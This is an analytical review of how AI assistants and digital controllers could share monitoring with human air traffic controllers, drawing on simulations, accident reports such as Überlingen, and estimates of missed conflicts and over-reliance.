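Short-term conflict alerts start immediately with the frame. The cue disappears when the controller looks at the aircraft or moves the mouse over it. In a conflict, she has to look at every aircraft involved. The system keeps checking until she has resolved the event. If that takes too long and she has not looked again for a while, the cues return.

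This improves on an earlier project, MINIMA, which highlighted any aircraft that the controller had not looked at for some time, whether or not it needed attention. Ohneiser and colleagues also drew on an experiment by Imbert and colleagues (2014), in which movement attracted attention better than colour did on large displays. They add that cues should not cover other information, or appear so often or for so long that they distract.

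Five Hungarian en-route controllers tried the system on one afternoon in January 2019. Each worked about an hour with it and an hour without. In 50 minutes of analysed traffic per person, the system raised 114 cues: 95 for handovers, 15 for medium-term conflicts and 4 for short-term ones. The controllers noticed 75 of them at the first level, 30 at the second and 9, all for handovers, at the third. They took an average of 8.3 seconds to notice a cue, or 3.1 seconds for conflicts.

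These times are encouraging, but Ohneiser and colleagues recorded eye movements only in the runs with cues, so the data can't show how soon the controllers would have looked without them. "Noticed" also means only that a controller's gaze came within a few centimetres of the aircraft. One controller zoomed out until the whole of Europe was on the screen to see whether the system would count all his aircraft as noticed at once.

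The ratings are mixed. Workload fell from 5.2 to 4.0 on a ten-point scale covering nine kinds of mental work, but average workload on a second scale stayed at 3.4. Self-rated awareness rose from 8.25 to 9.0 out of 10 on one questionnaire and fell from 5.84 to 5.72 out of 7 on another. Acceptance rose most, from 2.8 to 7.4 out of 10. The comparison may make the cues look more helpful than they are, because both versions used an experimental way of working that the controllers thought gave them poor awareness. In it, each controller handles aircraft all over the country instead of in one sector. With only five participants, the researchers did not test any difference for significance.

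The controllers' comments are perhaps more informative. They generally found the cues unobtrusive, although each of them received one about every two minutes, roughly the false alarm rate calculated in the previous section for a fairly accurate lapse detector. At that rate, controllers may tolerate a frame that disappears when they look at it, but not a spoken warning. A detector can therefore be less accurate if its cues interrupt less. One afternoon is too short to show whether controllers would start to ignore the frames after a month.

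One controller complained that the system sometimes drew attention away from a problem that needed it, and thought it might suit only trainees. Ohneiser and colleagues suggest a "working time" after the controller notices an important event, during which the system would hold back further cues. Several participants wanted to customize the handover cues. Others asked for cues on more events, including aircraft that do not keep to their cleared level.

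### What to explain, and where to show it

After a cue has drawn the controller's attention, she has to understand the problem, and reading about it takes time away from watching the traffic. Böhm and colleagues measured this in a second test of their two remaining designs, with four controllers and six other experts. Participants watched a still image of traffic until a tone announced a request from the digital controller about a conflict, an emergency or a direct route. They dealt with the request on a side display, then looked back at the image and tried to find what had changed.

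In the strip-based design, colours marked the aircraft under the program's control and those involved in the problem. A text box showed the program's planned action, with buttons to accept or decline it. The separate display showed the problem drawn on a copy of the radar picture, along with a short text and a choice of actions.

| | Flight strips | Separate display |
|---|---|---|
| Rating out of 10 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
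| Time to deal with the request | 19.6 seconds | 18.9 seconds |
| Looks back and forth between displays | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Changes noticed afterwards | 67% | 63% |
| Time to notice a change | 13.7 seconds | 13.6 seconds |

Böhm and colleagues think participants looked back and forth less with the separate display because they understood it better. The display may also have held their attention for longer stretches, which is not clearly good for someone who should be watching traffic. The design that participants preferred did not help them notice more changes. In both versions, a request took about 19 seconds, during which an aircraft at 480 knots covers 2.5 miles, and participants then missed about a third of the changes. These results are a rough guide to real traffic because participants saw a still image, while real traffic moves constantly and is already familiar to the controller.

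Participants wanted the interface inside the main radar display, which would remove the need to look away. They also wanted a picture of the problem with the important details highlighted. Böhm and colleagues recommend that the picture also show the future outcome, and that the controller be able to solve the problem without further knowledge.

This suggests that a warning should come with a very short explanation next to the aircraft, giving which one it is, what is wrong and how long she has. The longer reasons, such as why the AI rejected other solutions, can stay one click away. For aircraft that the AI controls itself, she has to see its plans early enough to refuse them, so each plan should appear well before the AI acts, with a deadline for refusing it.

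### A timed example

The two crossing aircraft from earlier sections show how these choices fit together. The eastbound aircraft is cleared to flight level 340 but is again climbing to 350, where the northbound one is cruising. This time it passes 340 when the two are 49 miles apart, four minutes before they would come within 5 miles of each other.

The software should ignore small deviations that correct themselves, so it waits until the aircraft is 200 feet too high. At 1,500 feet a minute, that takes 8 seconds. Processing at AISA's speed can add up to 10 more, so the first cue comes at about 20 seconds. The sequence below is an illustration, and nobody has tested these intervals.

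| Time since passing 340 | Time until separation is lost | Step, if the controller has not acted |
|---|---|---|
| 0:20 | 3:40 | A thin frame appears around both labels, with "cleared 340, at 345" beside the eastbound aircraft |
| 0:35 | 3:25 | A moving ring surrounds the eastbound aircraft, and a line joins the pair |
| 0:50 | 3:10 | A single tone sounds, and the text changes to "cleared 340, level at 350, conflict in 3 min" |
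| 1:15 | 2:45 | The same message appears on the planning controller's screen, so that he can speak to her |
| 2:00 | 2:00 | The existing short-term conflict alert goes off |

If the controller looks at both aircraft after the first cue, the system could delay the tone by 15 seconds, but it should not cancel the tone, because she may have looked without understanding. In the DLR system, a controller who kept looking at the pair but did nothing might never see a stronger cue. Only an instruction to one of the aircraft, or a change in its flight path, should end the sequence. If the software has no speech recognition, it won't detect the instruction until she enters it or the aircraft responds. It could at least hold back the tone while she is pressing the transmit button.

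Suppose she needs 40 seconds after a warning to decide on an instruction, give it, hear it read back and see the aircraft respond. A descent back to 340 at 1,500 feet a minute takes another 40 seconds. With an explicit warning at 0:20, she would restore 1,000 feet of separation with 2 minutes and 20 seconds to spare. With one at 0:50, she would have 1 minute and 50 seconds to spare. If the short-term conflict alert were her first warning, she would have only 40 seconds to spare. A missed first call to the pilot could take up 20 of those seconds, and a slower descent of 1,000 feet a minute would take up the other 20.

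Waiting from 0:20 to 0:50 therefore uses half a minute out of more than two, but it gives the controller a chance to act on her own. If she would correct seven out of ten such deviations within that time, an immediate tone would interrupt her needlessly in those seven cases, perhaps while she was already giving the instruction.

The later warning is also more certain. At 0:20 the aircraft may still climb safely through 350, so the software can report as fact only that the aircraft has passed its cleared level. The aircraft levels off at 0:40, so by 0:50 the software can report a conflict with much more confidence.

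With less time, the sequence would have to start at a later step. In the earlier version of this example, which left three minutes instead of four, the ring and the tone should probably both start at 0:20.

According to CORDIS, AWARE should reduce how often other safety alerts go off. In this example, that would mean she acts before 2:00. The number of alerts could also fall because controllers start turning aircraft that would have passed safely, so it would be a poor measure of success by itself.

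### Late alerts and missing alerts

Two recent American accidents show why designers shouldn't count on the last step. Neither was a test of an AI teammate, and both happened at airports, where aircraft are much closer together than en route.

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* is the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States. The NTSB told a Senate committee that the controller was working two positions at the time, one for the airport's runways and one for helicopters. The conflict alert first went off 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart, according to the NTSB's 2026 presentation on air traffic control.

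The alert did not prevent the collision, and 26 seconds is less than the time the example above allows for an instruction to take effect. The alert's design may also have made it less effective. In its 2026 presentation on the controller's performance, the NTSB noted that the alert looked and sounded the same however severe the conflict was. It went off often at this airport, and investigators were concerned that controllers had become desensitised to it. They favoured clearer cues about severity, which is the argument for graded warnings.

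The controller also expected the helicopter's crew to keep visual separation from the airliner, which was their responsibility, because this arrangement had worked many times before. That expectation made a slowly developing conflict harder to recognise, especially under a high workload. An alert that reports only that two aircraft are close can be consistent with it, because a crew that has the airliner in sight may also pass close to it. A warning that the helicopter was still converging and seconds from collision would have contradicted the expectation more directly, though whether that would have changed the outcome is unknowable.

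On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck, and both pilots died. The tower's system gave no alert. The truck had no transponder, so the system could not reliably determine its position and predicted no conflict, according to the preliminary findings reported in AP's *Firefighter heard ‘stop, stop’ before LaGuardia jet crash*. An AI with the same data would also have given no alert, unless its designers had made it show which vehicles it could not track.

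The controller noticed the danger and called "stop, stop, stop", but a firefighter in the truck who heard this did not know who it was for. According to PBS, he understood only when the controller said "Truck 1", and by then the truck was on the runway. An AI's warning can fail in the same way if a controller with 15 aircraft hears "conflict" and has to search for the pair, so the message should identify the aircraft first.

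## Dividing the monitoring between the controller and the AI

A warning system doesn't help if the AI misses a conflict and the controller has stopped looking for it. How often that happens depends on how they divide the monitoring. Both can watch everything, or the AI can take over either certain checks, such as whether aircraft keep to their cleared levels, or all checks on certain aircraft. The division can also change during a shift as the controller's workload rises or falls.

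### A second checker or a replacement

If an AI looks for conflicts in a sector and the controller keeps looking too, a conflict goes unnoticed only when both miss it. If the controller leaves the job to the AI, every conflict the AI misses goes unnoticed. In AISA's first experiment, controllers missed 16 of 78 conflicts and the software missed 10, which allows a rough estimate of the difference between the two arrangements.

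The number that both miss is the AI's 10 misses multiplied by the share of those 10 that the controller misses as well. If her misses have nothing to do with the AI's, that share is her usual miss rate:

10 × (16 ÷ 78) = 2.05

| What the controller does | Share of the AI's 10 misses that she also misses | Conflicts that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps checking, and her misses are unrelated to the AI's | 20.5% | about 2 |
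| Keeps checking, but finds the same cases hard | 100% | 10 |
| Checks less and misses half of all conflicts, unrelated to the AI's misses | 50% | about 5 |
| Stops checking | 100% | 10 |

Without the AI, the figure is 16 misses. On these numbers, even replacing the controller's check with the AI's would reduce misses, but adding the AI's as a second check could reduce them much more. The danger is that a provider introduces the AI as a second checker and expects 2 misses, while its controllers gradually check less and the true figure rises towards 5 or 10.

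If the same cases are hard for the controller and the AI, her checking adds nothing to the AI's, and she could hand over the monitoring without more cases being missed. The number of cases that both AISA and the controllers missed is unknown, but the overlap is probably partial. Software doesn't have lapses of attention or memory, and controllers know the cleared levels that AISA's conflict module lacked. But conflicts that develop suddenly are hard for both to detect.

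The estimate counts a conflict as missed by the controller if the short-term conflict alert went off, so the 16 may include conflicts she had seen but was slow to resolve. The table assumes that the AI warns the controller in time of every conflict it finds and that she acts on each warning. It leaves out false conflicts, and the 50 percent is only an illustration. If both the controller and the AI miss a conflict, the short-term conflict alert should still go off before any collision, but it is then the only warning left.

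### Handing over a check

The best checks to hand over to software are those it does well and people do badly. AISA's controllers failed to correct 18 cases of non-compliance in time, while the software reported every one. On those figures, a controller would lose nothing by leaving that check to the software, as long as she enters her clearances correctly. A second checker would be more useful for conflict detection, where the software missed one case in eight.

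Controllers' own preferences are similar. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, asked six controllers from EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre which tasks they would give to automation. The controllers preferred to keep short-term tactical decisions but were willing to share or hand over routine tasks and longer-term planning. They would accept automatic transfers of flights to the next sector if they could reject a transfer or make it early.

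A Swedish workshop found a more exact boundary between the controller's monitoring and the AI's. *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) describes DEMA, an assistant developed with LFV, the Swedish air traffic control provider. Two controllers tried two versions of it in a simulator, and five experts, one of them online, took part in the discussions.

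One version of DEMA contacted the controller from a neighbouring sector to agree a route close to the border, which the participants found workable. The other version offered to take charge of a flight and keep it clear of three others. The participants saw this as a problem because any of the other aircraft might ask for a new route at any time, and the participants couldn't predict how DEMA would respond. They also worried about losing their skills if DEMA handled most conflicts and handed back only the difficult ones.

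The participants then designed a third version themselves. A flight from Norway to Poland crosses Sweden and would save fuel by flying direct, but restricted airspace can rule out the direct route for up to 30 minutes. At present the controller must keep testing the route with a software tool. In the new version, she instructs DEMA once, soon after take-off, and it repeats the test and reports when the route is clear of the restricted airspace. She then spends about 10 seconds checking the route for conflicts.

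Responsibility is clear because DEMA has a single task, while the controller keeps the conflict check and the decision. DEMA's mistakes also have minor consequences. If it fails to report a direct route, the flight burns more fuel, but no aircraft loses separation. If it reports one too early, the controller still sees the route before approving it.

The two earlier versions were less clear about responsibility. Each request had a timer, and DEMA took a default action if the controller didn't answer in time, so a busy controller could agree to a request she had never read.

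More generally, if the work is divided by check, a controller who has to approve the software's solution may have to analyse the situation again to judge it. De Rooij and colleagues point out that this can take longer than solving the problem herself, much as an instructor has to follow everything a trainee does. *Synergies in the Skies* (2025), by DLR researchers, adds that if an AI does all the conflict detection and resolution, the controller will be out of the loop just when the AI needs her help with a conflict. Both groups prefer to give the AI whole flights instead.

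### Giving the AI its own aircraft

If the controller and the AI divide the traffic by aircraft, the controller still does every kind of task, but for fewer flights, so she has more chance to keep her skills. Maastricht's ARGOS project plans to divide traffic this way. The software would take routine flights, such as those cruising high across the sector, and controllers would keep flights that need several level changes or may interact with many others.

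The difficulty is that a conflict involves two aircraft, so dividing the aircraft does not neatly divide the search for conflicts. The simulation that de Rooij and colleagues ran with the six Maastricht controllers shows the size of the problem. There were 21 aircraft in the airspace on average, and the controllers kept 23 percent of the flight time for themselves, equivalent to about 5 aircraft. Those 21 aircraft make 210 pairs:

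- 10 pairs in which the controller has both aircraft
- 120 pairs in which the software has both
- 80 mixed pairs

When one aircraft in a pair was the controller's and the other was the software's, the controller had to resolve any conflict, because the software had no data on the controller's plans. A controller with 5 of the 21 aircraft was therefore responsible for 90 of the 210 possible pairs, or 43 percent. The aircraft in most of these pairs never come near each other, but the controller has to follow the software's 16 aircraft well enough to know which ones will.

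Each controller worked for 90 minutes with a simple rule-based program. The program kept its own aircraft apart by changing their levels, and brought them to their exit points at the right level. The display suggested whether the controller or the program should take each flight. For two controllers the suggestion depended on how far the flight had to climb or descend, and for two others on the sector it entered first. The display advised one controller to take every flight and another to delegate every flight. Most controllers largely ignored the suggestions, and three rejected dividing flights by sector. The controller who followed the sector rule most closely found it hard to handle a single flight of his own among many automated ones.

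All six paid less attention to the program's aircraft, although they knew they were still responsible for them. One was surprised by a short-term conflict alert between one of his aircraft and one of the program's, which he had not spotted among "a sea of blue aircraft".

The colour may have contributed to this. On Maastricht's operational displays, blue marks aircraft that a different controller is handling. The colour correctly shows who is doing the work, but may also suggest that the aircraft are somebody else's responsibility.

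A height boundary would be easier to remember. Böhm and colleagues received positive comments on giving the digital controller everything above flight level 365. But participants thought a rigid boundary would be complicated and unnecessary in an emergency, when the controller has to act quickly. An aircraft climbing from flight level 350 to 370 would also pass from the human controller to the digital one.

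De Rooij and colleagues recommend assigning flights that are likely to interact to the same team member, either the controller or the AI. This would leave fewer mixed conflicts, in which the controller handles one flight and the AI handles the other. But the software would have to predict which flights will interact, and a storm or a pilot's request could change that.

### DIRC, the digital controller

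The most developed system of this kind is DLR's Digital Interactive Reliable Controller, or DIRC. DLR built it as part of LOKI, a four-year project on cooperation between aviation staff and AI. The project's partners included EASA, IFATCA, and the German and Austrian air traffic control providers.

The idea came from an earlier project that aimed to replace the executive and planning controllers with one person. Gerdes, Jameel and colleagues (2022), in *The Automation Evolves*, planned the change in three stages. The pair would first get better tools, such as a display that guides their attention. One person would then work the sector with automated conflict detection, route generation and monitoring. In the last stage, a digital controller would handle simple traffic, and the person's role would become more supervisory. They planned to go beyond tools because current systems already automate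 much of the gathering and analysis of information but very few decisions.

In DLR's simulations, a single controller with extra tools managed traffic of up to 80 percent of a sector's declared capacity, the official limit on its traffic. But the large number of tools added workload, according to Böhm and colleagues. DLR therefore developed a program that could handle flights itself.

DIRC finds and resolves conflicts, coordinates handovers and sends instructions directly to aircraft, without needing the controller to confirm each one. The controller handles the other flights and oversees DIRC's. *Empowering Human-AI Collaboration in Air Traffic Control through Smart Interaction Design* (Tyburzy, Jameel and colleagues, 2024) describes an extra display, modelled on electronic flight strips, that lists the aircraft under DIRC's control and the instructions it has given. The controller can take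 over an aircraft from this display, and a separate area shows DIRC's requests for approval or for a transfer of control.

Hunger and Theis (2025), in *Importance of Delegation and Redelegation in Human-Autonomy-Teamed Air Traffic Control*, define four ways to change who controls an aircraft:

| Transfer | Who starts it | Who has the aircraft afterwards | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Controller | DIRC | Available only if DIRC can handle the aircraft and is allowed to |
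| Cancel delegation | Controller | Controller | Takes effect at once |
| Redelegation | DIRC | Controller | Urgent, so DIRC shows the reason |
| Request delegation | DIRC | DIRC | The controller has to agree |

Seven German and Austrian controllers tried these transfers in short scenarios in autumn 2024. The radar display worked but the digital controller behind it did not, and the researchers had assigned the aircraft in advance. The results therefore apply only to the procedure, not to how well DIRC controls traffic.

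Six of the seven controllers would delegate routine tasks, and six would delegate an aircraft that was just passing through once they had solved its conflict. Only one would delegate because of overload, which is a little surprising, since relief from overload is a main reason for having a digital controller. Perhaps an overloaded controller has no time to decide which flights are safe to delegate. Six wanted DIRC to request every flight it could handle, which would save them from looking for suitable ones.

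All seven expected DIRC to return emergencies and conflicts it could not solve. Five also expected it to return aircraft affected by weather or in mixed conflicts. DIRC could therefore return several flights to the controller during a thunderstorm, when she is busiest.

Some participants had to look closely at the display to notice that DIRC had returned an aircraft to them. Until the controller notices, DIRC has given up the aircraft and she doesn't know she has it. DIRC could keep the aircraft until she accepts it, but that only helps if DIRC can handle it safely for a little longer.

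### The 25 percent result

DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (June 2026) reports that people and DIRC together managed up to 25 percent more traffic in simulations than a sector's current maximum. It describes them as dividing tasks efficiently and agreeing who does what as they work. According to DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, European controllers took part and handled the traffic "safely and efficiently", and the aim is to let one controller work a sector.

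This figure is impressive if it holds up, but hard to assess. Neither announcement gives the number of controllers, the length of the runs, any losses of separation or any measure of workload. "Up to" suggests 25 percent was the best result, and the average may have been lower. The announcements also don't compare the result with that of two human controllers handling the same traffic in the same simulator. A declared limit has to be safe on difficult days too, so an experienced pair might exceed it in a simulation without any AI.

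The comparison also depends on how many controllers were working. If one controller with DIRC handled 125 percent of the traffic that two controllers handle today, the traffic per controller would be two and a half times as high. An increase that large would need stronger evidence than a 25 percent increase would.

### Modelling how controllers route traffic

To share a sector with a controller, DIRC needs some model of how that controller works. *Synergies in the Skies* describes how software might build one. The study consists of a framework and one worked example with recorded flights. It had no participants and did not measure anyone's awareness, although the paper's title refers to shared mental models.

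The software finds where past flight routes cross and joins the common crossing points into a network. The researchers treat this as the controllers' "mental" network because they assume that traffic flow reflects the controllers' decisions. The software then measures how closely current flights follow each of several networks and selects the closest match. It also estimates traffic complexity from the flights that pass the same crossing point within five minutes of each other, and counts crossing routes as more complex than parallel ones.

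The example used 432 flights recorded around a sector in northern Germany during six hours of 1 May 2017. Controllers had already resolved the real conflicts, so the researchers had one flight descend from flight level 350 to 300 to create new ones. For each of two conflicts, the software generated a short route, a route close to the original and a route that followed the network. It chose the network route for one aircraft and the route close to the original for the other.

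This shows that the parts of the software work together, but not that a controller would have chosen the same routes or that the model would help her work with DIRC. Two controllers can produce the same track for different reasons, such as avoiding a conflict or saving fuel. The model also covers only routing habits, which are one part of a mental model, and doesn't record whether the controller has noticed a particular conflict.

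The researchers planned a simulation with 10 controllers for the end of 2025 to examine how human-digital teams perform. The 25 percent figure may come from that simulation.

### Changing the division with workload

A fixed division of the monitoring can be wrong for much of a shift. One that suits the morning peak, for example, may leave the controller with too little to do at midday. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adaptable automation, in which the person changes the division, from adaptive automation, in which the system changes it.

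Adaptable automation leaves the controller in charge, but she has to realise that she needs help and spend time arranging it. Adaptive automation spares her that effort, but it may change her job when she isn't expecting it.

The CODA project chose adaptive automation with three modes. In the manual mode, the assistant monitors and informs. In the next, it recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm. In the most active mode, it starts the task and notifies the controller, who can veto it. The mode depends on the traffic, the number of tasks and an estimate of the controller's condition, both now and in the near future.

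Veyrié and colleagues limit all three modes to non-critical support tasks. The controller always keeps separation and conflict resolution, and the display shows who has each task. They also want the triggers for transferring tasks to be stable. If the assistant took over tasks whenever a workload score passed 70 out of 100, a controller whose score moved between 68 and 72 would keep losing tasks and getting them back. A designer could avoid this by having the assistant take over tasks at 75 and return them only when the score falls to 60.

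AWARE divides the work based on what the controller is doing. According to the University of Linz, the assistant would either help with her current task or do an unrelated one by itself. The project calls this adaptable, but by the definition above it is adaptive, because the system chooses the task. The aim is to keep her controlling traffic rather than supervising, so that she maintains her skills.

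In the earlier example, the controller was rerouting a northern flight around a storm while another aircraft was due for transfer in four minutes. The assistant could check possible routes for the northern flight, which would keep her involved and give her a second check. It could instead carry out the transfer, which would save her more time, but she might later look for an aircraft that has already left her frequency.

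It can also be hard to tell whether two tasks are unrelated. The new route around the storm, for example, might cross the path of the aircraft that the assistant is about to transfer. The system may also wrongly infer that the controller is working on the reroute and leave it to her while she is busy with something else, so nobody does it. A visible list of who has each task, like CODA's, would make that mistake easier to catch.

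The AWARE project expects controllers to handle more complex traffic with less workload, but it would need results from its simulations to support this.

### Whether workload falls or changes form

Delegating most flights doesn't necessarily remove most of the controller's work. In the Maastricht simulation, the program was responsible for 77 percent of the flight time, but the controllers still gave 51 percent of the clearances. They often took an aircraft briefly, gave it a direct route, which the program could not do, and handed it back, leaving the program with most of the flight time in which little needed doing.

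De Rooij and colleagues found no significant correlation between the share of automated flights and the controllers' workload ratings. Afterwards, the controllers tended to think the automation had reduced their workload. But nobody worked the same traffic without it, so the experiment can't show whether they were right. The simulator also had no radio calls, wind or delays by pilots, and the controllers' workload was mostly low.

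New tasks offset some of the work the AI saves the controller. She has to decide who takes each flight, follow what the AI is doing, judge its proposals and answer its requests. With 104 flights in about 90 minutes, she decides about a new flight roughly every 52 seconds. Understandably, the controllers in the workshop by Hunger and Theis thought even two mouse clicks per delegation might be too many.

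Handling the AI's requests can take up all the time it saves. Suppose a controller takes 20 seconds to solve a routine problem and 15 seconds to check the AI's solution. Over 30 such problems an hour, she saves 150 seconds. In DLR's interface tests, participants took about 19 seconds to deal with one request from the digital controller. At that rate, eight requests an hour would take about 152 seconds, which would use up the whole saving.

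The controller would save far more work if she didn't check the AI's solutions at all, but checking is how she catches its mistakes. The table of joint misses shows this trade-off. An AI can avoid some of it by taking tasks where an error does little harm, as DEMA does with direct routes.

### Spending the saved effort on more traffic

Providers will probably use some of the saved effort to handle more traffic. The de Rooij paper reports that Maastricht could use the effort ARGOS saves to work larger or busier sectors with the same number of staff, and DLR presents DIRC as an answer to rising traffic and staff shortages.

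Suppose an AI reduces the controller's work per aircraft by 20 percent and the provider then adds 25 percent more traffic. Her workload is back where it started, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, but she now has less time for each aircraft and more traffic than she could handle if the AI failed.

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the traffic. An increase from 16 to 20 aircraft is 25 percent, but the number of pairs rises from 120 to 190, or 58 percent. If conflicts grow roughly with the square of the traffic, AISA's 78 would become about 122. With the same miss rates, the joint misses would be:

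| What the controller does | Both miss, at the original traffic | Both miss, with 25% more traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps checking, with unrelated misses | 2 | 3 |
| Checks less and misses half | 5 | 8 |
| Stops checking | 10 | 16 |

In the last row, the extra traffic brings the number of missed conflicts back to the 16 that controllers missed without AI, though the number per flight would still be about a fifth lower. The miss rates might also rise, because a busier controller has less time to check.

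*Human Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2026) reports that simulations with CODA had fewer conflicts during peak traffic and no measurable change in the amount of traffic handled. CODA does not resolve conflicts itself, so the improvement may have come from the effort it saved controllers, which gave them more time to prevent conflicts. Bonelli still expects CODA to allow an increase in capacity, which would use up some of that time.

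*Synergies in the Skies* recommends more restraint, with the controller keeping a reasonable share of the flights even when the digital controller could take more. Ideally, the digital controller would take flights only when the controller would otherwise be too busy or stressed to keep her picture of the traffic. It is hard to see how a sector could plan for 25 percent more traffic on that basis, because the controller would then need the digital controller's help throughout every peak.

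A provider could instead use only part of the saving to handle more traffic. With 10 percent more traffic, the controller in the example would have 12 percent less work than before, and a sector in which she had stopped checking would have about 12 missed conflicts instead of 16.

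## How shared monitoring fails

A sector can safely take extra traffic because of an AI's monitoring only while that monitoring works. It can fail because the software breaks down, or because the controller's habits change while the software is working well. These changes in habit can build up over weeks of normal operation without visible harm until something else goes wrong, so a provider has to look for earlier signs.

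### Over-reliance

A controller over-relies on an AI when she checks it less than its accuracy warrants, and this may get worse as the AI improves. Suppose her sector has four conflicts an hour and the AI misses one in eight, roughly as AISA's module did. If she keeps looking for conflicts herself, she will catch a miss about every two hours, which strongly reminds her to keep looking. If the AI misses only one in a thousand, she will work about 250 hours between misses, and that experience may give her good reason to think checking is a waste of effort.

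If a proper check takes 15 seconds and a controller now accepts most of the AI's proposals in three, she probably isn't checking them. Another warning sign is that she looks less at the aircraft the AI is handling, as all six controllers did in the Maastricht simulation.

Controllers recognise the problem. Cindy Hendrikse, who worked as an air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers from South Africa, North America, Europe, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates for a doctorate in aviation law. Writing in allAfrica in August 2026, she listed complacency, over-reliance and declining manual skills among her main findings. The controllers said they did not trust AI to do their work, but none knew how their own operations already used it.

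A survey like this can show what controllers notice and worry about across many more systems than one simulation can cover. But controllers who have stopped checking may not realise they have, which is one reason the survey can't establish how common over-reliance is or whether it causes accidents. The article also gives no sample size or percentages.

Hendrikse started from a rise in South African general aviation accidents and incidents, which increased by 69 percent and 77 percent respectively in 2021–2022 over the year before. This is weak evidence against automation because the pandemic had probably reduced flying in the earlier year, and because general aviation is mostly private and other non-airline flying, much of which has little to do with automated control centres.

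Trafikverket's *Säkerhetsbedömning Ny Teknik 2030*, a Swedish study of "automation surprise", combined interviews and a survey with an analysis of an incident database. That seems a better design, because researchers can check what people remember against incident records.

One countermeasure is to let controllers experience the AI's failures in a simulator before they work with it. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, participants who encountered a failure early said they trusted the automation less afterwards, but this evidence consists of comments from eight people. Lower trust is also only useful if it leads controllers to check the AI more effectively.

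### An aid that stops without the controller knowing

Over-reliance is most dangerous when an aid has stopped working and the controller doesn't realise what she has lost. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One controller at the Zurich centre was responsible for both aircraft. According to the official report by the German accident investigation bureau, BFU, technicians were changing the centre's sector layout and had put his radar display into a fallback mode. He still had a radar picture, but he had lost the visual short-term conflict alert and the automatic matching of radar symbols to flight plans.

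The controller knew the system was in fallback mode and remembered that this raised the required separation from 5 to 7 nautical miles. But he was "not totally familiar with the features lost", and neither were most of the Zurich controllers investigators interviewed. A memo had announced the fallback mode without explaining that the visual alert would be missing. The system manager's briefing that evening did not go into the details either.

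| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:15 | The second controller leaves to rest, a common practice that management tolerated |
| 21:18 | The visual alert is no longer available |
| 21:23 | The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres are off |
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew call at flight level 360. The Boeing is 64 miles away at the same level, on a crossing path, and the controller does not notice |
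| about 21:33:00 | The visual alert would have appeared |
| 21:33:24 | An alert goes off at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre, whose controllers start telephoning Zurich 12 seconds later |
| 21:33:49 | Last chance to keep the aircraft properly separated with a normal descent |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 21:35:00 | An audible alert sounds in Zurich, and nobody in the room hears it |

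Under the system's settings, the missing visual alert should have appeared two minutes before the aircraft came within 6.5 miles of each other, the distance at which the audible alert sounds. It would therefore have given the controller about 49 seconds to decide and speak before the last chance at 21:33:49. BFU concludes that the visual alert would have drawn his attention to the pair and that he could have kept them apart. Instead, he was at the next workstation, trying to telephone an airport about a delayed Airbus.

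TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, then instructed the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction instead and also descended. BFU found that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS, so the missing alert was only one of several causes.

Nothing on the screen showed that the alert was missing, because a screen without warnings looks the same whether the sector is safe or the alarm is off. The same problem arises when an AI stops checking for conflicts. A designer could show the time of the last completed check beside each function and keep a visible list of functions that are off. The list should also show who has taken over each missing check. BFU similarly says that losing the aids need not have made the sector less safe if the centre had introduced procedures to compensate.

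Controllers also need to know when a function comes back. The telephones in Zurich were working again at 21:34:37, but the controller answered none of the four calls that came in before the collision. The BFU thinks this was very probably because nobody had told him that the system was back.

### Each relying on the other to watch

Zurich's operations manual required somebody to tell the neighbouring centres that the telephone lines were off but did not assign the task, and nobody told them. Two extra staff members were on duty to support the technical work, one of them to coordinate between the controllers and the technicians. The controller didn't know what they were there for, so he never asked for their help.

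An AI adds another team member that may appear to be responsible for a task. Suppose it checks flights against restricted military areas, using the published schedule. One area becomes active early, and the military announces the change by telephone. The planning controller takes the call and assumes the AI will find any flights heading for the area. But the AI has no record of the change, and the executive controller has stopped checking restricted airspace because the AI does it. Both controllers are doing their jobs as they understand them, and an aircraft flies into the area.

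The AI could detect some of these gaps by listing aircraft or tasks that neither it nor the controller has checked for several minutes. It could not list the early opening, which isn't in its data. For cases like that, the display would have to show what each check covers, for example "restricted areas: published schedule only".

People often close such gaps informally. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) cites field studies in healthcare, emergency management and military operations in which team members stayed aware of one another's work while doing their own, and stepped into each other's roles when necessary. A controller can't overhear a program the way she can overhear a colleague's telephone call, so a team with an AI depends more on a visible record of who has each task.

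### The same wrong data

Two checkers give little protection if both use the same faulty data. Suppose the controller and the AI each overlook 5 percent of problems, and their oversights are unrelated. Both will overlook 0.25 percent. Now suppose that in one case out of a hundred, an error in their shared data hides the problem from both:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.25%

The shared error makes joint failures five times as common. Improving the AI so that it overlooks only 1 percent would lower the joint failure rate only to about 1.05 percent, whereas halving the data errors would lower it to about 0.75 percent.

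When the controller and the AI rely on the same outdated data, the failure is hard to notice because they agree. At Überlingen, the paper control strips did not show that the two flights would meet. Both crews had clearances to fly direct to a later point, so the routes on the strips were out of date. A program that used only the planned routes would have missed the conflict too. The radar picture also lagged because it updated every 12 seconds. The Boeing's descent did not become clear on the display until 21:35:24, and an AI with the same radar feed could not have detected it sooner.

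Radišić and colleagues expect that an AI combining several sources will detect erroneous information by cross-checking them. This works only if the sources are independent. The AI can check the level the controller typed against the pilot's readback, which is independent of it, but a second copy of the typed level would repeat any error.

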